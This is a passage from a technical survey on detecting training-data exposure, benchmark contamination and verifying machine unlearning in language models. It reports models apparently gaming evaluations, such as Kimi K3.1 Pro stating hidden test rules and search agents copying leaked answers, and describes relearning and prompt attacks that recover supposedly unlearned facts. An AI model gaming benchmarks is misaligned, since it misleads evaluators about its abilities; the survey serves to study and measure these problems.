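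The guarantee also requires the known non-members to resemble the non-members among the candidates. In WikiMIA they do, because both groups consist of recent articles. In a real dispute, the candidates would probably all be older texts, whether or not the developer had used them. If the known non-members were recent, the method might list old texts as training data just because they were old. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee may fail when the two groups differ substantially. *Membership Inference Attacks with False Discovery Rate Control* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2025) presents a similar method for image classifiers. It also needs extra data from the same distribution as the training data. Error control makes a list of accusations more reliable when good comparison texts exist, but it doesn't help find them.

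### Adding context to detect training

Context exposure can itself help to detect training exposure. Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*, present a test for whole datasets called CoDeC (Contamination Detection via Context). If a model has never seen a dataset, an example from it usually makes the next one easier to predict, because it reveals the style, vocabulary and format. A model that has trained on the dataset already knows these, and the example may disturb its recall of the text that follows. CoDeC works as follows:

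1. Measure the average log-likelihood of one text from the dataset on its own.
2. Place another random text from the dataset before it, and measure the log-likelihood of the original text again.
3. Repeat this for the other texts, and compute the share whose log-likelihood fell.

If $\Delta(x_i)$ is the change for text $x_i$, the score for a dataset $D$ of $N$ texts is

$$S(D)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[\Delta(x_i)<0]$$

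where the term in the sum is 1 if the log-likelihood fell and 0 otherwise. If adding another biography makes 920 out of 1,000 composers' biographies less probable, the score is 92 percent.

The researchers tested CoDeC on 13 models with known training data. It separated datasets used in training from unseen ones with an AUC of 0.999, compared with 0.757 for the loss, 0.785 for Min-K% and 0.896 for the zlib ratio. Nearly all training datasets scored above 80 percent and nearly all unseen ones below 60 percent. These figures compare whole datasets, so they don't measure how well CoDeC would identify a single text.

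The unseen datasets were all newer than the training data, which is the same weakness as in WikiMIA. A second experiment partly addresses this. When the researchers fine-tuned four models on various datasets, the score for the dataset used in fine-tuning rose above 90 percent every time. The texts were the same before and after, so a difference in date cannot explain the rise. But fine-tuning is a concentrated form of exposure, and the training datasets in the main experiment were mostly large collections such as Wikipedia and GitHub. Neither experiment shows that CoDeC would detect a small benchmark that appeared once among trillions of tokens.

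A high CoDeC score also doesn't show that a particular text was in the training data. After fine-tuning on some questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, a model also got a high CoDeC score on MMLU questions it had not seen. Training on similar questions can therefore look like training on the test itself. Zawalski and colleagues consider it useful to detect both, because familiarity with a benchmark's style can also inflate a model's results on it.

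Some datasets and models give misleading results for other reasons. If a dataset consists of nearly identical texts, each one helps the model predict the next, and the score is low even if the model was trained on them. If the texts have little in common, the added example acts as noise, and the score can reach 60 percent even if the model never saw them. Adding labels such as "Question:" that were not in the training data lowers the score. The largest models also tend to score low. The researchers think this is because they rely less on memorization, but CoDeC may also be less sensitive for such models.

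CoDeC failed most clearly on GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, which scored above 99 percent on every dataset. Training for chat and reasoning had made the model tend to end the text and begin a reply, so adding an example lowered the log-likelihood whether or not the model had trained on the data. Before relying on CoDeC for a new model, an investigator should therefore run it on newly written, private texts, such as biographies of invented composers. If these also score above 90 percent, a high score for a benchmark is not evidence that the model trained on it.

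## Benchmark contamination through training and through search

Suppose a benchmark has 100 questions about composers, one of which asks where Ilse Varn was born, and an investigator finds the whole file, answers included, in a model's training data. It is tempting to dismiss the model's score. But the score is too high only by the difference between this model and the counterfactual model, which the same training would have produced without the file:

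$$\text{inflation}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(a_i-b_i)$$

Here $N$ is the number of questions, $a_i$ is the probability that the model answers question $i$ correctly, and $b_i$ is the same probability for the counterfactual model.

A test question in the training data raises the score only if the weights retain it, the model uses it during the test, and the model would otherwise have answered wrong. Bordt and colleagues found that later training can erase the effect. Suppose the weights retain 40 of 100 questions and the model uses this knowledge on 30. If it would have solved 24 of the 30 anyway, the leak adds about 6 points. On a harder test, where it would have solved only 3, the same leak adds 27.

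### Base models that recite the test

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) looked for leaked test questions in four open base models (models without post-training). Testers usually give a base model a few solved examples followed by a question. After answering, the model tends to keep writing questions and answers in the same format, and the software normally cuts it off. Qin and colleagues let the models continue and compared the output with the rest of the test.

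Some of the outputs were real test questions. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base was given problem 66 of HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. It solved the problem and then wrote out problems 67 to 70 in order, each with the benchmark's own solution. It also reproduced a typo in problem 67, "examble". In one run on OpenBookQA, a test of elementary science, 14 of the next 15 questions it wrote matched the test completely.

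This probe largely avoids the prefix problem, because no part of the recited question is in the input. A question counts as leaked only if the model reproduces the full question, any answer options or accompanying text, and the reference answer. Capitalization and spacing may differ, but a paraphrase or a different working program does not count. The table shows the share of each test that the models recited.

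| Benchmark | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Hy3-preview | MiMo-V2.5 | ERNIE-5.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming) | 9.1% | 6.7% | 73.8% | 96.3% |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 85.4% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.8% | 5.1% | 4.4% | 80.1% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 34.6% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 0.5% | 6.9% |
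| WinoGrande (ambiguous sentences) | 12.7% | 12.6% | 13.8% | 14.4% |

WinoGrande is an exception because it consists of twin sentences that differ in one word and have opposite answers. A model that reads one twin can write the other without having trained on it. All four models have similar match rates, as one would expect if the input supplied most of the text. Qin and colleagues do not count these matches as evidence of leakage.

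A test can be contaminated even when the probe's result is zero. The probe relies on a model continuing from one test question to the next, so it should work best when the training data contained the questions together in their published order. A developer who shuffled the questions among other text might produce a model that can give every answer but never recites the next question. The strict rule also discards partial matches. On MBPP+, another programming test, ERNIE recited 44.7 percent of the problem descriptions, but only 7.4 percent together with the accompanying tests and the reference code. Order tests and CoDeC don't depend on recitation.

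### Giving no credit for recited questions

To estimate how much leaked questions raised the scores, Qin and colleagues ran the benchmarks normally and then marked every recited question wrong. They call the result the Anti-Hack score. Averaged over 20 benchmarks, ERNIE fell from 85.17 to 68.55, and from first place among the four models to last. MiMo fell from 80.01 to 75.03, while DeepSeek and Hy3 lost only 1.5 and 1.3 points. About a third of these last two losses comes from WinoGrande, so the losses probably overstate the leakage.

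The Anti-Hack score assumes that the model could not have solved any recited question by itself. HumanEval+ shows that this assumption can be very wrong. It has the same 164 problems as HumanEval, but its tests are stricter and its reference solutions can differ. ERNIE recited 98.8 percent of the HumanEval+ problem descriptions, but only 6.1 percent together with their HumanEval+ solutions. Its Anti-Hack score is therefore 3.66 on HumanEval and 78.66 on HumanEval+, and the two scores can't both measure its ability to solve the same problems.

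One alternative is to look only at the questions ERNIE did not recite. The last column of the table can be calculated from the published scores and leakage rates.

| Benchmark | Original score | Anti-Hack score | Accuracy on questions not recited |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 98.6% | 14.2% | about 97% |
| GSM8K | 91.2% | 17.2% | about 86% |
| GPQA | 59.2% | 32.8% | about 50% |

By this estimate, contamination added about 5 points on GSM8K and 9 on GPQA, while the Anti-Hack score subtracts 74 and 26. ERNIE's 86 percent on GSM8K is close to DeepSeek's and Hy3's scores on the whole test. On GPQA, ERNIE correctly answered about 76 percent of the questions it could recite and 50 percent of the rest, which suggests that memorization helped it answer.

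The lower estimates are probably too low. If the training data contained the whole GSM8K test file, ERNIE also trained on the questions it didn't recite, and it may have learned their answers without being able to reproduce them exactly. The recited and unrecited questions may also differ in difficulty. The recitation is excellent evidence of training exposure, but the inflation could be anywhere in a wide range.

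### Hidden test rules in Kimi K3.1 Pro

A chat model normally answers and stops, so the evidence about post-trained models is less direct. Terminal-Bench 4.0 gives agents command-line tasks and checks the results with tests that the agents cannot see. In a report that Qin and colleagues summarize, Schaeffer and Räuker (2026) found that in 23.3 percent of attempts by Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, the output included rules from the hidden tests as if they were part of the instructions. This never happened with its predecessor, Kimi K3.

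Qin and colleagues repeated the experiment with one attempt per task. In one setting, the model simply worked on the task. In the other, they wrote the start of the model's reasoning to prompt it to list its instructions. An automatic judge then looked for rules that were in the hidden tests but not in the material the model had received.

| Setting | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Working on the task | 9 of 63 tasks | 1 of 63 tasks |
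| Listing its instructions | 34 of 66 tasks | 6 of 66 tasks |

One task is to write a four-part harmonization in the style of a Bach chorale, and the prompt doesn't specify vocal ranges. K3.1 Pro listed ranges for all four voices, exactly as the hidden test checks them. The model may have known the ranges because they are standard material in harmony textbooks, and guessed that a test would check them. That would show training exposure to music theory, which is not evidence of exposure to the test.

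LatchBio's *Surfacing Benchmark-Maxxing in Kimi-K3* gives some support to the idea of guessing. On the company's biology benchmarks, Kimi K3 constantly reasoned about a "grader", even when there was none. Despite this habit, K3 rarely stated hidden rules. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) describes K3.1 Pro as a post-trained version of K3. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) adds that it has the same base and, by Moonshot's account, received much more reinforcement learning. Both models therefore presumably learned the same music theory in pretraining. The additional training could have exposed K3.1 Pro to the rules, either as text or only through rewards, or it could have made the model better at guessing how answers will be graded.

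Another example is harder to explain by common knowledge. In a task about radioactivity in food, K3.1 Pro considered an extra correction and found a physical reason to make it, but left it out because its instructions supposedly forbade it. The task contained no such prohibition, and the hidden test accepted the uncorrected value.

Schaeffer and Räuker also edited a task file so that it contradicted a hidden rule, and K3.1 Pro kept applying the old rule. As with the edited biography of Varn, this suggests that the rule came from the weights rather than being inferred from the task file. But a model might also keep following a strong convention, such as the usual range of a tenor, so the test is most informative when the rule is arbitrary.

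Together, the results make some exposure to the hidden tests likely. Qin and colleagues call the stated rules only "candidates", and they did not measure how often their judge would find such rules in newly written tests. Without that false-positive rate, we can't tell how many of the 34 cases were good guesses.

### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real problems from public software projects. An agent receives the issue (the text reporting the problem) and a copy of the repository (the project's code) from that time. It must then write a patch, a set of code changes that makes the project's tests pass. The original patches are public, so any model trained on these projects may have seen them.

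OpenAI stopped reporting scores on this benchmark in February 2026. *Cross-Context Verification* (Song, 2026) reports that OpenAI had examined 138 failures of its o3 model and blamed flawed tests for 59.4 percent of them. Some tests required one particular implementation or checked behaviour that the issue did not mention. Such tests make contamination worse because they can reject a correct patch but still pass a model that remembers the original one. High scores on the flawed problems may therefore be a sign of training exposure.

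Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, tested directly what models remember. They gave each model a problem's identifier and a small part of the issue, without access to the code, and revealed more of the issue in each round. After each round, human experts checked whether the model had produced correct details that were not yet in the prompt. Every model tested recalled such details for more than 65 percent of the problems, and recalled part of the actual patch or its tests for more than 18 percent.

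The 18 percent figure is more useful because the larger one includes cases where a model only named the right file or function, which a programmer who knows the project could often do from a bug's description. The fix also becomes easier to work out as the prompt reveals more of the issue. Running the same procedure on problems newer than the models would show how much of the apparent recall is good guessing.

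### Modified tasks

Changing a benchmark's tasks can also make them unfamiliar. MaxxBench (Lo and Lo, 2026) alters the requirements or starting code of 89 programming tasks from an existing benchmark, such as by requiring lowercase filenames, and updates the tests to match. When Qin and colleagues ran both versions, Kimi K3.1 Pro's score fell from 83.8 percent on the original to 68.0 percent on the altered version, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's fell from 75.8 to 62.5 percent.

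These drops could mean that the models had memorized the originals, but the modified tasks may also simply be harder. A control is to make the same kind of change to fresh tasks that the models cannot have trained on, and subtract the drop there:

$$D=(S_{\text{original}}-S_{\text{modified}})_{\text{old tasks}}-(S_{\text{original}}-S_{\text{modified}})_{\text{fresh tasks}}$$

If a model loses 15 points on the old tasks and 12 on the fresh ones, only 3 points suggest familiarity.

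Chen and colleagues had such a control. They disguised the SWE-bench Verified projects in four ways without changing what the code did:

1. They reworded the issue.
2. They renamed files, functions and other parts of the project, so that "QuerySet", for example, might become "LedgerSuite".
3. They changed the order of definitions within files.
4. They rewrote the code near the bug, and ran the tests to confirm that the bug was still there and everything else still worked.

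With all four changes, the scores of four models fell by 6.0 to 14.4 points. Renaming had the largest effect of any single change. The agents also took more steps and spent over 80 percent of the extra steps exploring the project. On problems from after the models' release, the same changes made the agents slower but did not lower their scores. The changes therefore do not seem to make problems unsolvable in general.

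But a model can be familiar with a project without having memorized the solution to a test problem. Someone who has used a library for years would also find it harder to repair if everything in it were renamed. If the fresh problems came from less famous projects, the models were less familiar with that code to begin with, and the control would not separate knowledge of the project from knowledge of the patch. The drop is good evidence that SWE-bench Verified overstates how well these agents would do on unfamiliar code, but weaker evidence that they had seen the answers.

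### Fresh tests

Writing new questions avoids the difficulty of disguising old ones. Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues (2026) had software engineers write 284 new tasks about 18 public projects for *SWE Atlas*. They compared the agents' work with the reference solutions on two of the three kinds of task and found no clear sign that the solutions had leaked. They have also published the tasks, so this result applies only to the models they tested, not to later ones.

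Writing questions by hand is expensive, so *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (Islam, Baghbanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) uses AI models to generate them from textbooks. Developers can regenerate such a test whenever the old version may have leaked. Experts checked random samples and found wrong reference answers for 3 percent of the machine-learning questions and none of the finance questions. The textbooks may well be in the training data, which is acceptable for a test of whether a model knows their content. However, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 both helped write the questions and took the test, which might favour them.

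A lower score on a fresh test shows contamination only if the fresh test and the original benchmark are equally difficult. The ideal way to check is to give both tests to a model that has certainly trained on neither, such as one that predates the benchmark. If that model also scores lower on the fresh test, leaked questions alone do not explain the first model's drop.

### Repeated sessions

Song proposes a test that needs neither new tasks nor access to the weights. If a model remembers a patch, it should write the same patch every time, whereas a model that works out the solution should produce different versions. Song gave nine SWE-bench Verified problems to Claude Opus 4.6 in five separate sessions each, and combined three measurements into one number, which is higher the more the answers look like recall:

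$$C=\frac{5G+3(1-V)+2(1-s)}{10}$$

Here $G$ is the average similarity to the original patch, $V$ measures how much the five answers differ from one another, and $s$ is the standard deviation of the similarity. A score of 0.6 or more counts as contaminated.

On two problems from the web framework Django, the five patches were identical character for character and very close to the original patch. The model produced each in under six seconds, without any analysis. The patches fitted the project's files, which the model had not seen in these sessions, so it must have known the code from training. But a model that knows the code may be able to produce a short fix without having seen the original patch. Honest solutions will also be identical if only one sensible fix exists or the issue spells it out.

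Song reports a perfect separation between contaminated and genuine answers, but changed some of the labels after the experiment. One of the three problems suspected of contamination produced varied answers with a score of 0.509, so Song reclassified it as genuine. Song also moved another problem, originally chosen for its flawed tests, into the contaminated group after it scored 0.641. With the original labels, the separation would not have been perfect. Nine problems are also too few to set a threshold. For now, identical answers are a reason to look more closely at a problem, and varied answers don't rule out that the model remembers the main idea of the fix.

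### Answers in the task and its files

A model can also find the answer in its context without a search tool. Song cites a 2024 study by Aleithan and colleagues in which the issue text or comments already contained the solution for 32.67 percent of the successful patches. In other cases, the copy of the project included its later history, where an agent could find the original patch.

A test of the weights cannot detect these leaks. A model that has never trained on the project can copy the fix from the issue, and all models receive the same help. The remedy is to edit the text and delete the later history before the test starts. Song deleted the later history for all nine problems. Some real bug reports do suggest a fix, so a developer who wants to measure everyday usefulness may choose to keep them. The score then measures whether the model can apply a suggested fix, which is usually easier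 than finding one.

### Answers found by searching

A model with a search tool can find a benchmark's answers online while it is being tested. Han and colleagues at Scale AI described this problem, search-time contamination, in 2025. They detected it by checking whether an agent's search had returned pages from Hugging Face, a website that hosts many benchmarks. This check can miss answers posted on forums and study websites, and it can flag pages about a benchmark that don't contain its answers.

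*Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of contamination. At the lowest, the search results include an address associated with a benchmark or exam questions. At the next, the agent opens a page that contains the question or its source text but not the answer. At the highest, the page contains both the question and the answer. The researchers detected the lowest level from address patterns, the next from overlapping text, and the highest by using another model as a judge. On one dataset where humans checked every case, the judge found 83.3 percent of the leaked answers and raised no false alarms.

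The paper's main experiments tested Tongyi DeepResearch, an open search agent, on six medical benchmarks. The table shows the results for MedMCQA, which uses questions from Indian medical entrance exams. The last row combines two of the paper's groups.

| What the agent found | Questions | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| No sign of the benchmark | 533 | 90.2% |
| Benchmark-related addresses only | 934 | 84.4% |
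| The question without the answer | 115 | 61.7% |
| The answer | 507 | 94.9% |

Finding the answer clearly helped, but the agent did worse at the lower levels. This is probably because agents tend to search longer on hard questions, which gives them more chances to come across benchmark pages, and not because the question text harmed the agent. This selection also makes it difficult to estimate the score inflation by comparing groups. If the agent would otherwise have answered the 507 questions as well as those in the second row, finding the answers raised its overall score by about 2.6 points. If the 507 questions were harder than average, the effect was larger.

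Changes within a single search are better evidence of cause. On MedMCQA, 19 percent of the agent's provisional answers were correct just before it found a leaked answer and 79 percent just after. The first figure is artificially low because Wang and colleagues counted a missing provisional answer as wrong. In one example, the agent found the answer on Chegg, a study website, and abandoned its own reasoning.

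Wang and colleagues estimate that contamination through search inflated an agent's score by up to 4 percent on 149 biology and chemistry questions from Humanity's Last Exam. This appears to be the difference between its overall score of 24.83 percent and its score of 20.78 percent on questions with no sign of contamination. But the agent found explicit answers to only three of the 149 questions, and these could have added at most 2 points to its overall score. Differences between the questions may account for much of the rest.

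A high leakage rate also does not necessarily inflate scores much. Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 questions from MedQA, a test based on US medical licensing exams. It scored 97 percent without web search, so leaked answers could raise its score by at most 3 points. With search, it scored 99 percent.

Wang and colleagues recommend giving all agents the same closed collection of documents and publishing complete records of their searches. The collection also needs to be checked for leaked answers. Valyu Deep Research, which seems to search mostly curated medical sources, encountered no leaked answers on MedQA, but its leakage rate was 78 percent on PubMedQA, whose questions come from abstracts in the medical database PubMed.

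### Search tests passed from the weights

Benchmarks can also fail in the opposite direction, when a model passes a search test without searching. BrowseComp asks for facts that should take a long time to find on the web. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) reports that MiniMax M2.5, with no tools and four attempts at each question, still answered 44.5 percent of the questions correctly at least once. The other models tested this way answered about 20 to 26 percent.

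Training can contaminate a benchmark even if the test questions were never in the training data. For example, a model that has trained on many separate pages about Ilse Varn may identify the composer from a description of an obscure festival appearance. Its score would then overstate its ability to discover information, though a search for leaked test questions would find none.

The researchers also let the agents search a fixed collection with every document supporting the answer removed. The average share of questions with at least one correct attempt fell from 26.1 percent without tools to 6.2 percent with this search. *LiveBrowseComp* concludes that the agents mainly use search to confirm guesses from memory and go wrong when they find no confirmation. But the remaining documents included deliberately misleading ones, and Cheng and colleagues had already shown that irrelevant text can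 suppress a model's knowledge. The drop therefore shows that searching can override a correct memory, but not how often the agents merely confirm guesses when the evidence is available.

The new benchmark has 335 questions, each dependent on an obscure fact published in the 90 days before its construction. Without tools, every model scored below 2 percent. With search, the 11 models scored 28.0 to 43.2 percent, compared with 51.4 to 77.3 percent on BrowseComp. The paper gives the drop as 25 to 40 points, but the individual drops in its results table range from about 14 to 36. Human searchers solved 31 percent of the new questions and 30 percent of the BrowseComp questions, so the new questions are not generally harder to research.

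The rankings also changed. DeepSeek v3.2 had the lowest BrowseComp score of the 11 models but overtook five of them on the new test. This fits the explanation that some models had benefited more than others from what they had learned in training. Recent, obscure pages may also be harder for the agents' search tools to find, which could account for part of the overall drop.

The advantage of fresh facts will not last, because later models may train on them. The benchmark is also public on Hugging Face, so an agent could find the questions there during a test. Before each new evaluation, testers should repeat the closed-book run and check the search records.

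### Matching the remedy to the route

Preventing one kind of contamination can do nothing to prevent another. Blocking search doesn't stop a model from using questions it memorized in training, and a new test can still be contaminated if someone posts the answers after its release.

| Route | Remedy | What the remedy leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Test questions and answers in the training data | New questions written after training | Answers posted later, which a search agent can find |
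| Hidden test rules learned in post-training | New hidden tests with different, arbitrary rules | Information that developers gain from repeated scores on the new tests |
| Familiarity with a public software project | Private or disguised projects, with fresh tasks as a control | Solutions stated in the task description |
| Answers in the task text or project history | Editing the text and deleting the later history | Solutions the model memorized in training |
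| Answers found through search | A closed and checked document collection, or blocked websites and a review of search records | Questions and answers the model memorized in training |
| Facts in a search test already known from training | A closed-book run, and questions about recent, obscure facts | Leaked answers on the web, and later models that train on the same facts |

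## Verifying that a model has unlearned something

Suppose a company has trained a model on a biography of Ilse Varn, and Varn asks for its removal. Deleting the file from the company's servers does not change the weights, so the company applies an unlearning method to the model. A user then asks where Varn was born, and the model says it doesn't know. The weights may still hold the birthplace, as with any closed-book failure.

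### The model that unlearning should produce

Unlearning aims for the counterfactual model, which the same training would have produced without the chosen data. Researchers call the data to remove the forget set and the rest the retain set. The surest way to get the counterfactual model is to train again on the retain set alone, but this is usually far too expensive. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) calls an unlearning method exact if it produces every possible model with the same probability as retraining would, so matching a retrained model's answers on a list of test questions is not enough to make a method exact.

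Looser definitions allow some difference. In the version that Baluta, Lamblin and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning in- vs. out-of-distribution data in LLMs under gradient-based methods*, use, a method passes if for every set $B$ of possible models

$$e^{-\varepsilon}\Pr(\theta_{-F}\in B)\le\Pr(\theta_U\in B)\le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr(\theta_{-F}\in B)$$

where $\theta_U$ is the unlearned model and $\theta_{-F}$ the retrained one. With $\varepsilon=0$ the two are indistinguishable, and with $\varepsilon=0.1$ no outcome is more than about 10 percent more or less likely than under retraining.

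By this standard, a model that still answers "Tromsø" may have unlearned the biography perfectly, since it could have learned the birthplace from other pages. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026) therefore uses "untraining" for removing the effect of particular texts, and keeps "unlearning" for removing a concept or behaviour wherever the model picked it up. A company that promised to remove the biography's effect can keep that promise by untraining it, but to make the model ignorant of the birthplace, it would also have to remove the effect of those other pages.

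### How unlearning methods work

Most methods train the existing model a little further, with two aims. Peng, Afshar and colleagues (2026), in *Forget to Know, Remember to Use*, write the usual objective as

$$\mathcal{L}(w)=-\lambda_f L_f(S_f,w)+\lambda_r L_r(S_r,w)$$

Here $w$ stands for the weights, $S_f$ for the forget set and $S_r$ for the retain set. $L_f$ and $L_r$ are the model's losses on those sets, and $\lambda_f$ and $\lambda_r$ set the balance between them. Because of the minus sign, training that lowers the total makes the model worse on the forget set while keeping it good on the retain set. The main families of unlearning methods differ in how they make the model worse on the forget set.

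| Family | What the extra training does | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Raising the loss | Makes the original answers less and less probable | Gradient ascent, gradient difference |
| Preference-based | Treats the original answer as a response to avoid | NPO, DPO |
| Relabelling | Teaches adjusted probabilities that give the original answer less weight | UNDIAL |
| Disturbing activations | Pushes the numbers the model computes for forget-set text away from their normal values | RMU |

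These methods change what the model does with certain text, in the hope that the result resembles retraining without that text. They don't search the weights for the birthplace and delete it. Sometimes the result clearly differs from retraining. When Baluta and colleagues raised the loss on typical texts, the rest of the model's performance fell quickly, although leaving those texts out of training would not have caused that drop. Raising the loss on unusual texts hardly affected the rest of its performance, as with retraining.

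Much of the research uses TOFU (Task of Fictitious Unlearning), a set of 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors. Researchers fine-tune a model on all of them and then try to remove what it learned about 1, 5 or 10 percent of the authors. The questions and answers about those authors are called the forget set. Because the authors are invented, the pretraining data can't have included them. Repeating the fine-tuning without the forget set takes little compute, so researchers can compare the unlearned model with one that was never trained on that data. A score called forget quality measures how closely the two models' behaviour on the forget set matches.

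A high forget quality score can be misleading. Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026) found in *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* that several methods scored above 0.91, yet 73 to 84 percent of responses to adversarial prompts still leaked supposedly removed information, close to the original model's 87.5 percent.

### Reading a removed fact from a passage

The target model never trained on Varn's biography, but it outputs "Tromsø" if a user pastes the biography into the prompt and asks for the birthplace. So an unlearned model should answer correctly when the biography is in the prompt (open-book) and fail when it isn't (closed-book). Peng and colleagues tested whether unlearned models do this.

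They fine-tuned two models, Gemma-2B-IT and Qwen3-8B, on TOFU and applied the six unlearning methods in the table above to 5 percent of the authors in that dataset. They then asked the models direct questions about those authors, with no added text, and contextual questions, which came with a passage. In the main test, the passage was the correct answer from the dataset. Another model scored the replies from 0 to 1.

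On Gemma, all six methods lowered the contextual score, by 15.5 to 100 percent. On Qwen, five of the six lowered it by 13.4 to 100 percent, and UNDIAL left it almost intact. In one case, the passage said that the invented author Hina Ameen grew up in Karachi. After NPO, Gemma answered that she grew up in Tokyo, and after RMU it produced meaningless fragments.

Failures like these show that the unlearned model differs from the target model, but not why. The weights might still hold the fact, with the extra training blocking any output that resembles it. Or the training might have damaged the model's handling of the author's name so badly that it can't process a sentence containing it, whether or not the fact survives. Passing the contextual question isn't evidence of removal either, since the original model also passes. The test detects one kind of difference from the target model and doesn't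 directly measure what the unlearned model retains.

Peng and colleagues compared the scores with those of the model before unlearning, which had already learned the answers and may have relied less on the passage. A model never trained on text about the authors would be a better comparison. The choice probably matters little here, because any model of this kind can easily copy an answer from a one-sentence passage.

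To repair the damage, they add a third term to the objective:

$$\lambda_c\,\mathrm{KL}\big[P_w(y\mid d,q)\,\big\|\,P_0(y\mid d,q)\big]$$

$P_w$ gives the current model's probabilities for an answer $y$ to question $q$ with passage $d$ in the context, and $P_0$ gives the original model's. The term penalizes the model when the two differ. The table shows the scores for three methods with and without the term.

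| Model and method | Direct, without term | Direct, with term | Contextual, without term | Contextual, with term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, NPO | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.81 | 0.98 |
| Gemma, RMU | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.99 |
| Gemma, UNDIAL | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.82 | 0.98 |
| Qwen, NPO | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Qwen, RMU | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.97 |
| Qwen, UNDIAL | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.97 | 0.98 |

The contextual scores return almost to the maximum, and the direct scores barely change, except that with NPO the model forgets slightly less. The gains persist in tests that bury the answer in longer passages or add conflicting statements, though the scores are lower.

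This is an improvement for a company that wants a usable model, but it makes the contextual test less informative for someone trying to verify removal. The new term trains the model on the removed facts in the same format the test uses, so a pass no longer suggests that the rest of the model resembles one that never saw them. RMU's direct score of almost zero also suggests a difference from such a model. A model that had never seen anything about a particular author from Kuwait would still produce fluent guesses about Middle Eastern influences, and some would be partly right.

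### Using some removed facts to find others

A more direct approach looks for the information itself. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, start from a strict definition. Take a question whose answer nobody could guess from other knowledge, such as whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. If unlearning has removed the answer, the weights should look the same whichever year is correct. Formally, the unlearned weights $U(\theta)$ and the answer $Y$ share no information:

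$$I(U(\theta);Y)=0$$

Nobody can compute this for a real model, so they approximate it with an experiment:

1. Choose facts that reveal nothing about each other, such as the years of unrelated historical events, and apply an unlearning method to all of them.
2. Split the facts into five groups of 157. Train the unlearned model on four groups.
3. Test it on the fifth.

Training a model on the date of one event cannot teach it the date of an unrelated event. If the model now does well on the fifth group, those dates must already have been in the weights, and the training only undid whatever kept the model from giving them.

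They tried three methods on Llama 3 8B: gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers. For facts the model had learned in pretraining, the methods hid most of the information without removing it. Accuracy on the fifth group recovered to at least 88 percent of what the original model scored after the same training, when unlearning had cut accuracy on other material by no more than 5 percent.

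Two further experiments make the result more convincing. In one, Deeb and Roger gave the same training on four groups of random birthdays to a model that had never learned any of them. Its accuracy on the fifth group was at most 31.2 percent, little better than guessing among four options, so the procedure does not create much knowledge by itself. In the other, they taught a model the birthdays using only the first half of its layers, then froze those layers and applied unlearning to the second half, so the birthdays were certain to remain. Accuracy fell from 98 to 35 percent after unlearning, and the test brought it back to 83 percent.

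The outcome was different when unlearning could change the whole model and the facts came from fine-tuning. RMU still hid the birthdays, but for the other two methods the recovered accuracy was below 35 percent of the original model's. That could well mean nothing was recovered. If the original model scored 90 percent, 35 percent of that is 31.5, almost exactly the score of the model without the birthdays. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning changes a model only superficially and is easier to reverse. They tested only one such dataset, but the result suggests that a method that succeeds on TOFU, whose facts all come from fine-tuning, may fail on a biography the model learned in pretraining.

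Failing to recover the facts does not prove that they were removed. If a method hid each fact in a different part of the model, training on some facts might not reveal the rest. Newer methods resist the test better. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) applied the test to a method that changes less prominent components of the model's activations, and recovery was consistently lower. The comparison used models that had forgotten equally well and predicted ordinary text about equally well, which matters because a badly damaged model might also fail to recover. In *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025), giving the model part of the forget set brought back little beyond that part.

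### Tests that teach the answer

Many recovery tests have looser controls on what information they add to the model. *BLADE* (2026), for example, fine-tunes the unlearned model on the forget set itself and measures how much knowledge returns. Any model would learn something from this, so the speed of relearning might indicate a leftover trace only when compared with how fast a model with no trace would learn.

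Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, show that the problem also affects tests that seem safe. They took Phi-1.5, a model released before TOFU existed, and fine-tuned it on multiple-choice questions about some of the fictitious writers in TOFU. Its accuracy on held-out questions rose significantly, although it had no way of knowing the answers. The correct options presumably share a pattern that a model can learn. If fine-tuning an unlearned model on the retained writers improves its answers about the forgotten ones, this effect may be the reason.

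The same doubt applies to *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), which found that training on harmless data could restore removed TOFU answers if the sentences had the same form as those in the forget set, while data on the same topic often could not. This may well expose hidden knowledge, but the same procedure should first be run on a model that never trained on TOFU's fictional authors.

Prompts can carry answers too. Feng and colleagues consider an earlier experiment in which an automatically optimized prompt of 100 tokens raised an unlearned model's accuracy to about 55 percent on a test with fewer than 1,300 four-option questions. Specifying that many correct options takes roughly

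$$1300\times\log_2 4\times0.55\approx1430\text{ bits}$$

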